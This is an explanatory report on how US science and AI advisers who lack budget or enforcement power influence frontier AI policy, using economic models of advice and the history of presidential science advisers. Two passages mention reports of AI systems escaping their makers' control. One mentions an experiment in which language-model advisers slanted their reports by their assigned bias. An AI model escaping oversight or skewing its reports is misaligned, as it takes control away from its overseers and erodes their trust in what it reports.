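# How Expert Advisers Without Budget or Enforcement Power Shape Frontier AI Policy

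## Who the advisers are and which powers they lack

The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the US president on science and technology, which now includes frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Congress created the job in 1976, and Michael Kratsios holds it in 2026. The director can tell the president that a new model seems dangerous, but cannot stop a company from releasing it or order another agency to test it. OSTP's own budget is a few million dollars a year, which would pay for little of the testing.

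Many of the people in the US government who understand advanced AI best work in White House offices, on outside councils, in a small testing center at the Commerce Department and on the staffs of members of Congress. What they achieve on AI safety mostly depends on other people's decisions.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, shows how the president's science adviser, often the OSTP director, is consulted on decisions that other officials make. Trump told the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to consult the science adviser and build, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency must also consult the science adviser before determining which models count as "covered frontier models".

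### Five powers

"Influence" is a loose word for what such people have. It covers at least five separate powers: advising, drafting, coordinating, spending and enforcing.

Advisers give information or recommendations to the person who will decide, and some bodies do little else. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose members come from outside the federal government, exists to advise the president, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). By November 2026, Trump had commissioned the council to write a report on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

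Advisers can draft policy, but someone else signs it. In a January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump gave the science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto and the national security adviser 180 days to write an AI action plan. They had to coordinate with several other officials, including the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to use that term and gave the science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If later rules use the definition, its wording will determine which systems they cover.

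OSTP does a good deal of coordinating, which means getting agencies to work to one plan by calling meetings, settling who does what and taking disputes to more senior officials. Its staff chair or co-chair most of the committees of the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body for science policy, as Blevins (2023) explained in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, an overview for Congress.

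A coordinator probably needs the president's backing more than technical knowledge, though. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, coordinated the agencies on AI for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October 2026 Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the group's mandate as reconciling a bitterly divided Cabinet. Trump had not said what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its members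 do have powers through their regular posts; the Federal Trade Commission, for example, can take companies to court. The group's own first assignment was a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due in 120 days, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), which quoted the Wall Street Journal.

Spending requires budget authority, the legal power to commit public money. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) shapes the request that the president sends to Congress. Congress then appropriates the money by passing laws that set how much agencies may spend and on what, and the agencies spend it.

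Blevins divided the president's side of this into four steps, and the science office has a part in each:

1. OSTP asks agencies for their research priorities and writes a joint memorandum with OMB on what the administration wants to fund.
2. Agencies prepare their budgets, with advice from OSTP, and send them to OMB. OSTP does not review the proposals before they go.
3. Agencies negotiate with OMB, while OSTP comments on whether their proposals fit the president's priorities.
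4. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices. OSTP advises.

The president's budget figure is only a request to Congress. For fiscal year 2021 the White House asked for $5.54 million for OSTP, and Congress gave it $5 million. A year later the White House asked for $5.54 million again, and Congress gave OSTP $6.65 million. Other agencies, universities and foundations pay many of the people who work at the office. Its budget request for fiscal 2023 covered 46 full-time posts, while a staff list from October 2022 had 136 names.

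Enforcing means compelling a company or agency to act, or penalising it for not acting. ABC News contrasted AI oversight with car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The closest AI equivalent is the Commerce Department's testing center, originally the AI Safety Institute and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has $10 million a year and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

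### Who holds what

Most posts combine several of these powers, usually with limits.

| Post | Advise | Draft | Coordinate | Spend | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP director | Yes, by statute | Plans, definitions, parts of orders | Yes, mainly on research | Own small office only | No |
| Outside advisory councils | Yes | Own reports only | No | No | No |
| White House AI adviser | Yes | Plans and orders, for the president to approve | As far as the president backs it | No | No |
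| Agency chief AI officer | Yes, to the agency head | The agency's AI policies | Inside the agency, and through a council that OMB chairs | Recommends | Only over the agency's own use of AI |
| CAISSI | Yes, from test results | Voluntary guidelines | Some, with companies and other agencies | About $10 million a year | No |
| Legislative staff | Yes, to members and committees | Bills and reports | Informally, between offices | No; members vote on the money | No |
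| OMB | Yes | Memoranda and the budget request | Yes, across agencies | Shapes requests; Congress appropriates | Over agencies, not AI companies |
| Cabinet department | Yes | Regulations, where a statute allows | In its own field | Yes, what Congress appropriates | Yes, where a statute allows |

In practice, advisers' powers can differ from these formal ones. In spring 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISSI, which is part of Lutnick's department. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. An adviser had in effect gained a say over a testing program without a new statute. Such an arrangement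 could end if the next commerce secretary doesn't want it.

In its September 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted ten executive-branch groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. It also counted 94 AI requirements, in laws, executive orders and guidance, that applied across the government or had government-wide effects.

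Seven of the ten groups are either OSTP or bodies that it houses, oversees or co-chairs, so they are not ten independent sources of advice. The duties GAO listed for them are mostly advising, coordinating, consulting and sharing information. One working group, whose job is to coordinate federal AI research, is also responsible for "ensuring the safety and security of AI systems."

Most of the 94 requirements concern how the government buys, uses and studies AI. Agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems, publish AI strategies and have a chief AI officer, and OMB must run a training program. The government could meet nearly all of the requirements in full without changing how a frontier developer tests a model before release.

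### What an executive order or an OMB memorandum can do

Much of the advice that has any effect ends up in one of two kinds of document, and both have limits that advisers cannot avoid through careful wording.

In an executive order, a president can direct agencies to use the powers and money they already have and set deadlines for doing so, but cannot appropriate money or give an agency power over companies that no statute provides. Trump's order of June 2026 applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it leaves agencies' legal authority and OMB's budget role unchanged. It gave the OMB director 30 days to find out whether any existing grant programs had money to spare for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities.

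The same order set up a voluntary arrangement for early government access to frontier models, ruled out mandatory licensing and gave nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. Its cybersecurity sections told the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding directives, but these protect civilian federal systems and do not govern what AI companies build.

Orders are also easy to undo. Joe Biden's October 2023 order had more than 100 requirements for agencies, by GAO's count, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

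An OMB memorandum is narrower. It binds federal agencies, which have good reason to take it seriously because OMB handles their budget requests. An April 2025 memorandum, for instance, required agencies to write policies on generative AI. Memoranda affect companies mainly as suppliers. OMB can tell agencies what terms to put in contracts for AI models, and a developer that wants the sale may accept them, but OMB has no say over how the developer tests a product it sells to everyone else. Memoranda also do not last much longer than orders. In April 2025 OMB replaced two of its memoranda, one of them only seven months old.

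### From advice to reduced risk

Getting a sentence into an order is an achievement for an adviser, but it's a long way from making anyone safer. The distance has five rungs, and the early-access scheme in the June 2026 order fits them well:

1. **Advice given.** Someone tells a decision maker how long the government should have a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.
2. **Advice adopted in text.** A time limit goes into the order. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days and the signed version up to 30, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.
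3. **Output produced.** An output is a document or procedure that a directive produces, such as a guideline, plan or committee. Here it is the voluntary framework, due 60 days after signing.
4. **Behaviour changed.** A developer hands over a model that it would otherwise have kept to itself, or delays a release because of what government testers found.
5. **Risk reduced.** Attackers do less damage with AI than they would have done.

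A safety-relevant outcome is a fourth-rung change in what developers or agencies do that bears on severe risks, such as a change in testing, incident reporting, security or release decisions. The fifth rung is the ultimate goal, but severe harms are rare and nobody can observe the ones that didn't happen, so evidence about behaviour is usually the best available.

Advisers' outputs are much easier to count than their effects. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", with five principles for the design and use of automated systems. No company had to follow it, so its effect depends on who acted differently afterwards.

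Advice can also reach developers directly. A government tester who finds a flaw and tells the developer may get it fixed within days, without any order, plan or committee. Anyone who looks only at official documents will miss that kind of influence.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Even when a developer's behaviour changes, it is hard to show that a particular adviser caused the change, partly because so much advice is secret. The president's science adviser can give advice confidentially, as Blevins noted. The executive branch has claimed that close presidential advisers cannot be compelled to testify to Congress, although several committees and the only court to rule directly on the question have rejected the claim. When GAO was preparing its 2025 review, officials at OMB and OSTP declined to meet its auditors, though OSTP sent written comments.

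Presidents tend to choose advisers who already agree with them. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI "czar", shared Trump's skepticism about new AI regulation, according to *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). Sacks may have persuaded Trump not to regulate, or Trump may have picked Sacks because he had already decided not to. Sacks left the post in the spring of 2026, and in September Trump was still promising not to hinder the industry. That fits the second explanation slightly better, but it doesn't rule out the first, since Sacks stayed on as an outside adviser and Trump could have remained persuaded after he left the post.

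Several people usually try to influence the same decision. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a memo by the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials had wanted the early-access period in the June order cut from 90 days to 14. The signed order set it at 30. Perhaps industry won most of what it wanted, or perhaps someone inside the government stopped the number from falling further. BGR also found that the signed order added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult, where the draft had gone directly to the head of the department's standards institute. Comparing drafts reveals changes like these, but it doesn't identify who made them.

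Sometimes an adviser and the president are reacting to the same news. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. An adviser who had recommended such a pact in August might look influential, though the reports alone would have been enough to prompt Trump's request.

The case that advisers influenced a decision is more persuasive if their advice was on record beforehand, if the decision maker had been leaning the other way, and if the final text contains a technical detail that no one else was asking for. A former official's memory of having been influential and a president's public thanks are much weaker evidence.

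## When a decision maker follows expert advice

A president can overrule any adviser, but doing so sensibly takes knowledge that the president may not have. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) develops this idea into an economic theory of bosses and subordinates. It defines formal authority as the right to make a decision and real authority as effective control over it. A president who signs an order without being able to judge its technical sections has formal authority over them, but whoever wrote them has the real authority.

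### When a president rubber-stamps a proposal

Here the boss is a president and the subordinate is an adviser. They face several possible policies, which look alike until somebody studies them, and at least one would be very bad. The president has probability E of finding out what the policies would do, and the adviser has probability e.

- If the president finds out, the president picks their own favourite, whatever the adviser recommends.
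- If only the adviser finds out, the adviser recommends the adviser's favourite. The president accepts it, because it will probably do some good by the president's lights too, and choosing blind would be dangerous.
- If neither finds out, nothing happens.

So the adviser has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a president fully understands one AI decision in ten and the adviser eight in ten. The adviser then controls 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the decisions. If the president had time to fully understand half of them, the adviser's share would drop to 40%.

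How hard the president studies depends on how closely the president and the adviser agree. Let B be the president's gain from their own favourite policy, and α the average fraction of B that the president gets from the adviser's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of studying, the president expects to gain EB + (1 − E)eαB, so a small increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B per unit. With e at 0.8, that is 0.28B if the two nearly agree (α = 0.9) and 0.84B if they mostly disagree (α = 0.2), which gives the president three times as much reason to study in the second case.

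An overloaded president finds each extra hour of study harder to spare, so E falls and the adviser gains control. Urgency has a similar effect because it leaves less time to investigate before acting. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, though they don't model it formally, that an adviser whose proposal the president would dislike might hold it back until there is little time to examine it. A president who knows this should examine late proposals most carefully.

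A president who checks every AI memo closely may also get worse memos, because advisers who expect to be overruled have less reason to learn the subject.

The assumption that fits AI policy least well is that an uninformed president prefers the adviser's proposal to doing nothing. A president who thinks most rules for AI companies do harm will be content to do nothing and, if overloaded, will leave the adviser's memo unread.

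### How much a biased adviser can say

Many decisions about AI are about amounts, such as how many days the government should have to test a model before its release. An adviser can then slant the advice by degrees instead of just naming a favourite. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information still reaches the decision maker when the adviser can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Economists call such messages "cheap talk". The main theorem still stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected its proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

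In the standard example, the adviser observes a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The decision maker doesn't see θ and chooses an action a. The decision maker's loss is (a − θ)² and the adviser's is (a − θ − b)², so the adviser always wants an action higher by b than the decision maker does. Both know b.

Suppose the scale from 0 to 1 represents 0 to 100 days of testing, and θ is the period the president would choose with full information. With b = 0.05, the adviser always wants five days more than θ. If the president took the adviser's number at face value, the adviser would overstate θ by five days. If the president then subtracted five days, the adviser would overstate it by ten. In a military version from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, an adviser who likes intervening tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious.

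Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "short", "medium" or "long", and the president picks the middle of the range that the word covers. The adviser will use the words honestly only if, at each boundary between ranges, the adviser is indifferent between the two neighbouring words. At a boundary t, the adviser's ideal action t + b must therefore be halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges, so each range must be 4b longer than the one below it.

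The lengths must also add up to 1, which makes the first of N ranges 1/N − 2b(N − 1) long. That has to be more than zero, so N ranges are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three words. "Short" covers 0 to 13 days, "medium" covers 13 to 47, and "long" covers 47 to 100. The president responds with about 7, 30 or 73 days, respectively.

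The decision maker's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the president would lose with N equal ranges, and the second is the extra loss because the bias makes them unequal. The total here is about 0.016. A president with no advice would choose 50 days every time and lose 1/12, or 0.083. Taking the square root of each loss and converting it to days shows that advice reduces the typical error from about 29 days to 13. Once b reaches 0.25, even a two-word vocabulary fails and the advice conveys no information.

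The vagueness hurts the adviser as well as the president. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, shows that the adviser's expected loss equals the president's plus b², the square of the adviser's bias. The president allows for the bias, so the average testing period is the same as it would be with an unbiased adviser.

An adviser who is known to want more testing gives the most precise information when saying that a model needs very little of it, because "short" narrows the answer to a 13-day range, while "long" leaves a 53-day range.

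The president may ignore the adviser even when b is tiny. If the president ignores every message, the adviser has no reason to make the messages informative, so the president is right to ignore them. Economists call this a "babbling" equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. The figures above assume that the two settle on the most informative equilibrium, which both prefer.

Laboratory experiments support the direction of these results more than the exact thresholds. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reviews literature showing that people pass on less information as their interests diverge, but often reveal more than the theory predicts. In the paper's own experiment, language models played the adviser and mostly reported θ plus b, so a listener who knows b can subtract it to recover θ. Human officials probably also reveal more than a purely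 strategic adviser would, so a bias of 0.25 need not silence them completely.

### Consulting the adviser or letting the adviser decide

A president could also let the adviser decide. The adviser would then choose θ + b, and the president's loss would always be b². With b = 0.05, that loss is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss from consulting the adviser.

| Bias b | Messages the adviser can use | President's loss from consulting | President's loss from delegating |
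|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Delegating is better for the president until b reaches about 0.29. When b is between 0.25 and 0.29, the president would gain nothing by asking for the adviser's opinion, but would still do better by letting the adviser decide than by deciding alone.

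In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found more generally that a decision maker should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is surprising, since a veto seems to protect against bad proposals. The likely reason is that the adviser starts proposing what will survive the veto, while the decision maker still doesn't know enough to use it well.

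Later papers found exceptions, in which a decision maker does better by consulting an expert than by delegating the decision. An expert who will make the decision alone is free to study only what serves their own ends. Deimen and Szalay (2017) found that, in some problems, an expert who must persuade someone else learns things that are useful to both, which makes consulting better. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, found that consulting can also be better when the decision maker is unsure how biased the expert is. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official through a senior one whose bias is opposite to the junior's. For some levels of disagreement, the senior official's filtering makes consulting the better choice.

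Deimen and Szalay's exception seems the most relevant to frontier AI, where advisers still have much to learn and must choose which risks to study.

A White House adviser rarely receives full delegation, because a president cannot give the adviser powers that Congress gave to a department. A president or cabinet secretary can, however, make a habit of accepting the adviser's drafts. Howard Lutnick's invitation to Michael Kratsios to help run CAISI was an informal arrangement of this sort. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss can encourage subordinates to keep learning by building a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, but frontier AI may well be one of those matters.

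### Evidence that others can check

All the limits on cheap talk arise because the adviser can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, who published separately in 1981, with starting a different line of research, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose the adviser who wants longer testing can prove that the right period is at least some number of days. An adviser with proof of 100 days will show it, because otherwise the president will treat the case as an average one. The president can then conclude that an adviser who shows nothing has proof of fewer than 100, so an adviser with proof of 99 will show it too, and so on down the scale. In the end, an adviser stays silent only when there is nothing to show. Economists call this "unraveling", and it happens even when the adviser's bias is well above 0.25.

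*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) explains that an adviser who wants a higher action will disclose fully if they can prove that the true number is no lower than claimed, but not if they can only prove that it is no higher, because they would rarely want to use that proof. A test in which an AI model writes working attack code is therefore useful to a worried adviser, because it proves that the model is at least that capable.

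Unraveling also depends on the president knowing that the adviser has run the test. Otherwise, silence could mean either a reassuring result or no result. Few presidents can assess a technical test themselves, so in practice "checkable" means that somebody the president trusts can check it. That person needs time, access and no great bias of their own.

### Timing

The models so far begin with a decision that somebody has to make. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked how an issue comes up for decision in the first place. He interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s and described three largely separate streams. Officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and politics changes with elections, appointments and the public mood.

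Occasionally the streams meet, and a "policy window" opens. Some windows open predictably, such as when a budget is due or a law expires. Others follow a crisis or a change of administration. Windows tend to close quickly, so the people who benefit are usually those who already have a proposal and present it as a solution to the current problem. On this account, an adviser may spend years on a plan that nobody wants and then see it adopted within weeks.

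Kingdon's account is hard to test because a policy window is easiest to recognise after a policy has gone through it. Still, the account fills a gap in the economic models. Overload keeps most issues from reaching the president, which is bad for advisers, but it also keeps the president from closely examining the few that do. The alarming reports of September 2026 about AI systems escaping their makers' control got the president's attention, and an adviser with a finished draft that week would have faced fewer questions than usual.

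### What to look for

If these theories are roughly right, they should show up in the record of AI advice in several ways.

1. Advisers who share the president's goals should get more proposals through with less checking. Since presidents tend to pick such advisers anyway, the best evidence would be a case in which the adviser learned something unexpected and the president's position then moved.
2. Evidence that outsiders can check should change more decisions than equally alarming claims that rest on the adviser's word. The difference should be largest for advisers the president distrusts.
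3. Advisers should have most control over technical details, in matters the president has already decided to deal with, when time is short. They should have least over questions that the president follows personally.
4. Suspected bias should reduce influence even when the adviser is honest, because the president reacts to the bias they believe is there. An adviser with investments in AI companies would find it hard to convince a worried president that a model is safe, but a warning from the same person should carry more weight than usual.

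Aghion and Tirole suggest a few ways to measure real authority. One is to count how often bosses overrule a subordinate, although this misses the proposals that subordinates drop because they expect to lose. Another is to see whom outsiders try to influence. If lobbyists spend their time on an adviser with no formal powers, they presumably think the adviser affects decisions.

### Rival advisers, public advice and agencies

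The basic models have one adviser, who speaks privately about one number, but a president has many advisers. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second expert who knows as much as the first. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision maker does best to consult only the less biased one. The president can't keep both honest by always following the lower of their two numbers, because if the first adviser exaggerates slightly, the second prefers to go along with it.

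Advisers are more useful when they have opposite biases. Consulting both is always better than consulting one, unless both are extremists. A White House could therefore learn more from one adviser who wants stricter AI rules and another who wants looser ones than from two cautious experts.

Advice can also be more credible when it covers several things at once. In Wolitzky's example, a seller of two goods cannot convince a buyer that both are excellent, but can credibly say which one is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, an adviser who always wants more regulation may be believable on whether cyberattacks or biological weapons deserve attention first.

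*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) shows that a public study can change what a private adviser can credibly say. In the paper's example, a regional manager wants a bigger factory than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. An optimistic public forecast widens the disagreement, so headquarters has more reason to doubt the manager's account of local conditions. Frightening news about AI could do the same if it made the adviser want much stricter rules and the president only slightly stricter ones. In the testing example, a rise in the bias from five days to ten would cut the adviser's messages from three to two. When the advice itself is public, the adviser may word it for Congress, AI companies and possible future employers instead of for the president.

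The cheap-talk models also end when the decision maker chooses an action, with no step for carrying it out. A president who decides on 30 days of testing still needs an agency to find testers and a company to hand over its AI model.

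## Science advisers to US presidents since 1957

US presidents have had a White House science adviser for most of the years since 1957. The adviser's duties have changed little, but the adviser's influence has varied greatly, so the post is useful for studying what makes presidents listen to advice.

### Sputnik and the committee

Harry Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee inside a defence planning office in 1951 but never asked it for advice. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, reports that its members nearly resigned together. They found little encouragement in Dwight Eisenhower's first years either.

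On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eleven days later Eisenhower met the committee. Its chairman, the physicist Isidor Rabi, was a friend from Eisenhower's time as president of Columbia University. Rabi urged Eisenhower to appoint a science adviser, and James Killian, the president of MIT, suggested a committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower agreed to both. By December 1 Killian had the job, and the old committee had moved into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). This was a policy window of the kind Kingdon described, because the scientists had a proposal ready when Sputnik made the president want it.

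PSAC had 18 members, who served four-year terms and met for two days a month. Several hundred other scientists sat on its panels, according to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to *Advice and Dissent* (1974) by the physicists Primack and von Hippel. Primack and von Hippel explain in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* that a decision maker usually already has plenty of information on major decisions. PSAC instead offered an independent check on agencies whose recommendations were sometimes self-serving. Zuoyue Wang's history of the committee, *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008), likewise stresses its members' skepticism about what technology could do.

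### The nuclear test ban

Eisenhower was interested in a ban on nuclear tests before PSAC existed, but the scientists he heard from opposed it. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told him that stopping the tests would be "a crime against humanity."

In early 1958 an Ad Hoc Working Group under the physicist Hans Bethe, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), studied whether a halt to nuclear testing was technically feasible. The group could not agree whether a halt would give the United States a net military advantage. But in April PSAC itself advised that a halt would greatly favor the United States technically if it began soon after the next series of American tests. It reasoned that the country was ahead and would stay ahead longer if both sides stopped.

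Within weeks Washington and Moscow were arranging a conference of experts on how to detect secret tests. James Fisk of PSAC led the American delegation to Geneva that summer, and treaty negotiations began on October 31, with American testing suspended. Then data from the latest American explosions showed that the experts had been too optimistic about detecting underground tests. PSAC issued a statement on the problem in January 1959, although doing so weakened the case for the treaty the committee wanted.

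Eisenhower left office without a test ban treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The treaty that John Kennedy signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

The advisers gave Eisenhower a technical case for a test ban to weigh against Teller's opposing case, though the idea of a ban wasn't theirs and he was also under growing pressure over radioactive fallout. They also supplied the experts for the talks. Having found the government poorly prepared, they sought continuing technical work on arms control in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Arms Limitation Follow-Up Studies*, a memorandum written after Geneva.

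### Missile defence

In November 1957 the Army proposed a $6.7 billion system to shoot down nuclear missiles. Eisenhower consulted the President's Science Advisory Committee and turned the proposal down because the technology was inadequate. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that Kennedy attacked him for this in the 1960 campaign but, as president, listened to his own science advisers and also refused to build the system.

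The advisers' main technical objection was that an attacker could get past the missile defence with extra warheads and decoys. Many also feared that it would start a new arms race. Both objections still stood in 1967, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior senators were pressing Lyndon Johnson to build the system, and Richard Nixon was threatening to make it an election issue. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, invited all the past presidential science advisers and everyone who had directed the Pentagon's research to meet Johnson. All but one, the research director then in office, advised against building the system. In September Johnson approved a "light" version, officially to defend against China.

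In his announcement, McNamara cited the scientists' opposition to a heavier, anti-Soviet system but left out that nearly all of them opposed the light one too. Bethe and several others took their case to Congress after losing the argument in private.

Nixon announced a revised system, Safeguard, in March 1969, and his administration consulted PSAC three days later. Almost all its members thought deploying Safeguard was senseless. The administration asked them to keep their views confidential, but offered the Senate one member, Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to endorse a very limited deployment.

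David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outside scientist he had talked to about the Safeguard missile defence system. Two days later Panofsky told senators that Safeguard was a mistake, and that he and Packard had talked for about half an hour after meeting by chance at an airport. In 1970 the Pentagon's research director said that an expert panel had found that Safeguard's equipment would do its job. Two panel members wrote to the Senate that the panel had made no such finding.

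The scientists' testimony turned a technical matter into a close vote in 1969, when the Senate approved the first two Safeguard sites only because the vice president broke a tie. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union then limited missile defences, and the United States finished one site, which it shut in 1976.

### The supersonic airliner

The federal government began paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1963. President Kennedy said three problems might justify stopping the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and intolerable sonic booms. Primack and von Hippel argue in *The Supersonic Transport* that the project had all three by 1969.

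Nixon ordered two reviews that year. Richard Garwin, a physicist on PSAC, led one, and his panel recommended ending the project. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, privately agreed, writing that the government should not subsidise an aircraft that had neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. Nixon went ahead with the project and kept Garwin's report secret.

DuBridge then defended the project. "I am a soldier," he told a congressman, explaining that the president had decided and he would support the decision. His successor, Edward David, campaigned for the aircraft and also refused to release the report. Garwin, who was only a part-time adviser, accepted invitations to testify against the aircraft. He told Congress that it would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. The Senate voted 52 to 41 against further funding in December 1970, and Congress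 ended the project in 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion.

Garwin's noise figures were the kind of evidence that should, in theory, persuade others, because other engineers could check them. But he was one of many critics. Primack and von Hippel suggest that the most effective scientist in the campaign may have been William Shurcliff, who ran a protest group of about 4,000 members from his home and used only public information. They also think Congress withdrew the money mainly because it had other priorities.

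### Nixon abolishes the committee

After winning re-election in 1972, Nixon accepted the routine resignations of the members of the President's Science Advisory Committee and appointed nobody to replace them. In 1973 he abolished the White House office that supported the committee and divided its work between the National Science Foundation and the National Security Council.

*White House Office of Science and Technology Policy provides in-house science advice* (Evans, 2025) links the abolition of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) to its members' public attacks on Nixon's defence programs. Some White House staff had also come to see PSAC as a "science lobby" that wanted public money for universities.

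Public dissent probably ended the committee, but it had already lost much of its influence. Johnson overrode its advice on missile defence in 1967, before current and former members took the issue to Congress. By then the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles and space technology, and presidents had less need of the scientists who had reassured the country after Sputnik.

### What the 1976 Act requires

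Congress responded by writing the job into law. Gerald Ford signed the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act in May 1976. It created OSTP, with a director whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The director must:

- advise the president on the scientific side of national concerns, including the economy, national security, health and the environment;
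- evaluate the scale, quality and effectiveness of federal work in science and technology;
- advise on federal research budgets;
- help the president to lead and coordinate federal research.

These duties all fall on the director. The Act doesn't oblige the president to meet the director, follow the advice or explain why not. The director has no direct authority over agencies or OMB either, as the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, pointed out in a 2020 report. The law made it harder for a president to do what Nixon did, but a president can still ignore the office or leave its top job empty. (Congress also had its own advisers by then, in the Office of Technology Assessment.)

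Presidents later added two councils by executive order. Bill Clinton created one of them, the National Science and Technology Council, in 1993 to coordinate agencies' research and science policy. The president chairs it and Cabinet secretaries are members, but they rarely attend, and staff from OSTP and the agencies do the work.

The council had more effect on presidential decisions under Clinton than it has had since. It issued six directives ordering policy reviews, and Clinton drew on the results in eight decisions. It issued no such directives in the next two decades. According to the Congressional Research Service, reports from the science community recommended giving the council the same authority as the National Security Council. The reports argued that it had less influence than the security council, partly because of differences in statutory authority, staff and budget.

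PCAST, the council of outside advisers that George H. W. Bush created in 1990, is the nearest thing to a successor to PSAC. Its members are unpaid, and each president re-establishes it. Bush held its first meeting at Camp David and took part in others. Clinton and George W. Bush met its chair or members only occasionally and briefly. Barack Obama met its co-chairs several times to discuss particular studies. Donald Trump appointed no members until October 2019, almost three years into his first term.

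### Borrowed staff and empty posts

Of OSTP's 71 staff in February 2020, only 25 were its own political or career employees. Another 34 were on loan from federal agencies, and most of the rest were fellows, consultants or people on loan from outside the federal government. OSTP's own full-time posts fell from 36 in the mid-1990s to 19 in 2018.

The president's budget request for fiscal 2024 sought about $8 million and 42 posts for OSTP, compared with $137 million and 533 posts for OMB, according to *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Blevins and Roan, 2023). OMB has a much broader job, but its size also lets it assign people to follow an agency for years. Most of OSTP's borrowed staff leave after a short stay and take their knowledge of how the government works with them.

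Borrowing people brings in current expertise that the office could not otherwise afford, but it also creates conflicts of interest. An official on loan may favour the agency they will return to. Politico reported in 2022 that money from Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive with interests in AI, had indirectly paid two people at OSTP, including, for six weeks, its chief of staff. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation denied having undue influence and called OSTP "chronically underfunded."

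The coordinating bodies have even fewer resources. The National Science and Technology Council has no appropriation and depends on contributions from agencies, which totaled about $17 million in 2018. The National AI Initiative Office, which Congress created to coordinate federal work on AI, had no budget of its own in 2023. For most of the time up to then, it had the equivalent of three full-time staff, all on loan, and a federal advisory committee asked for at least six.

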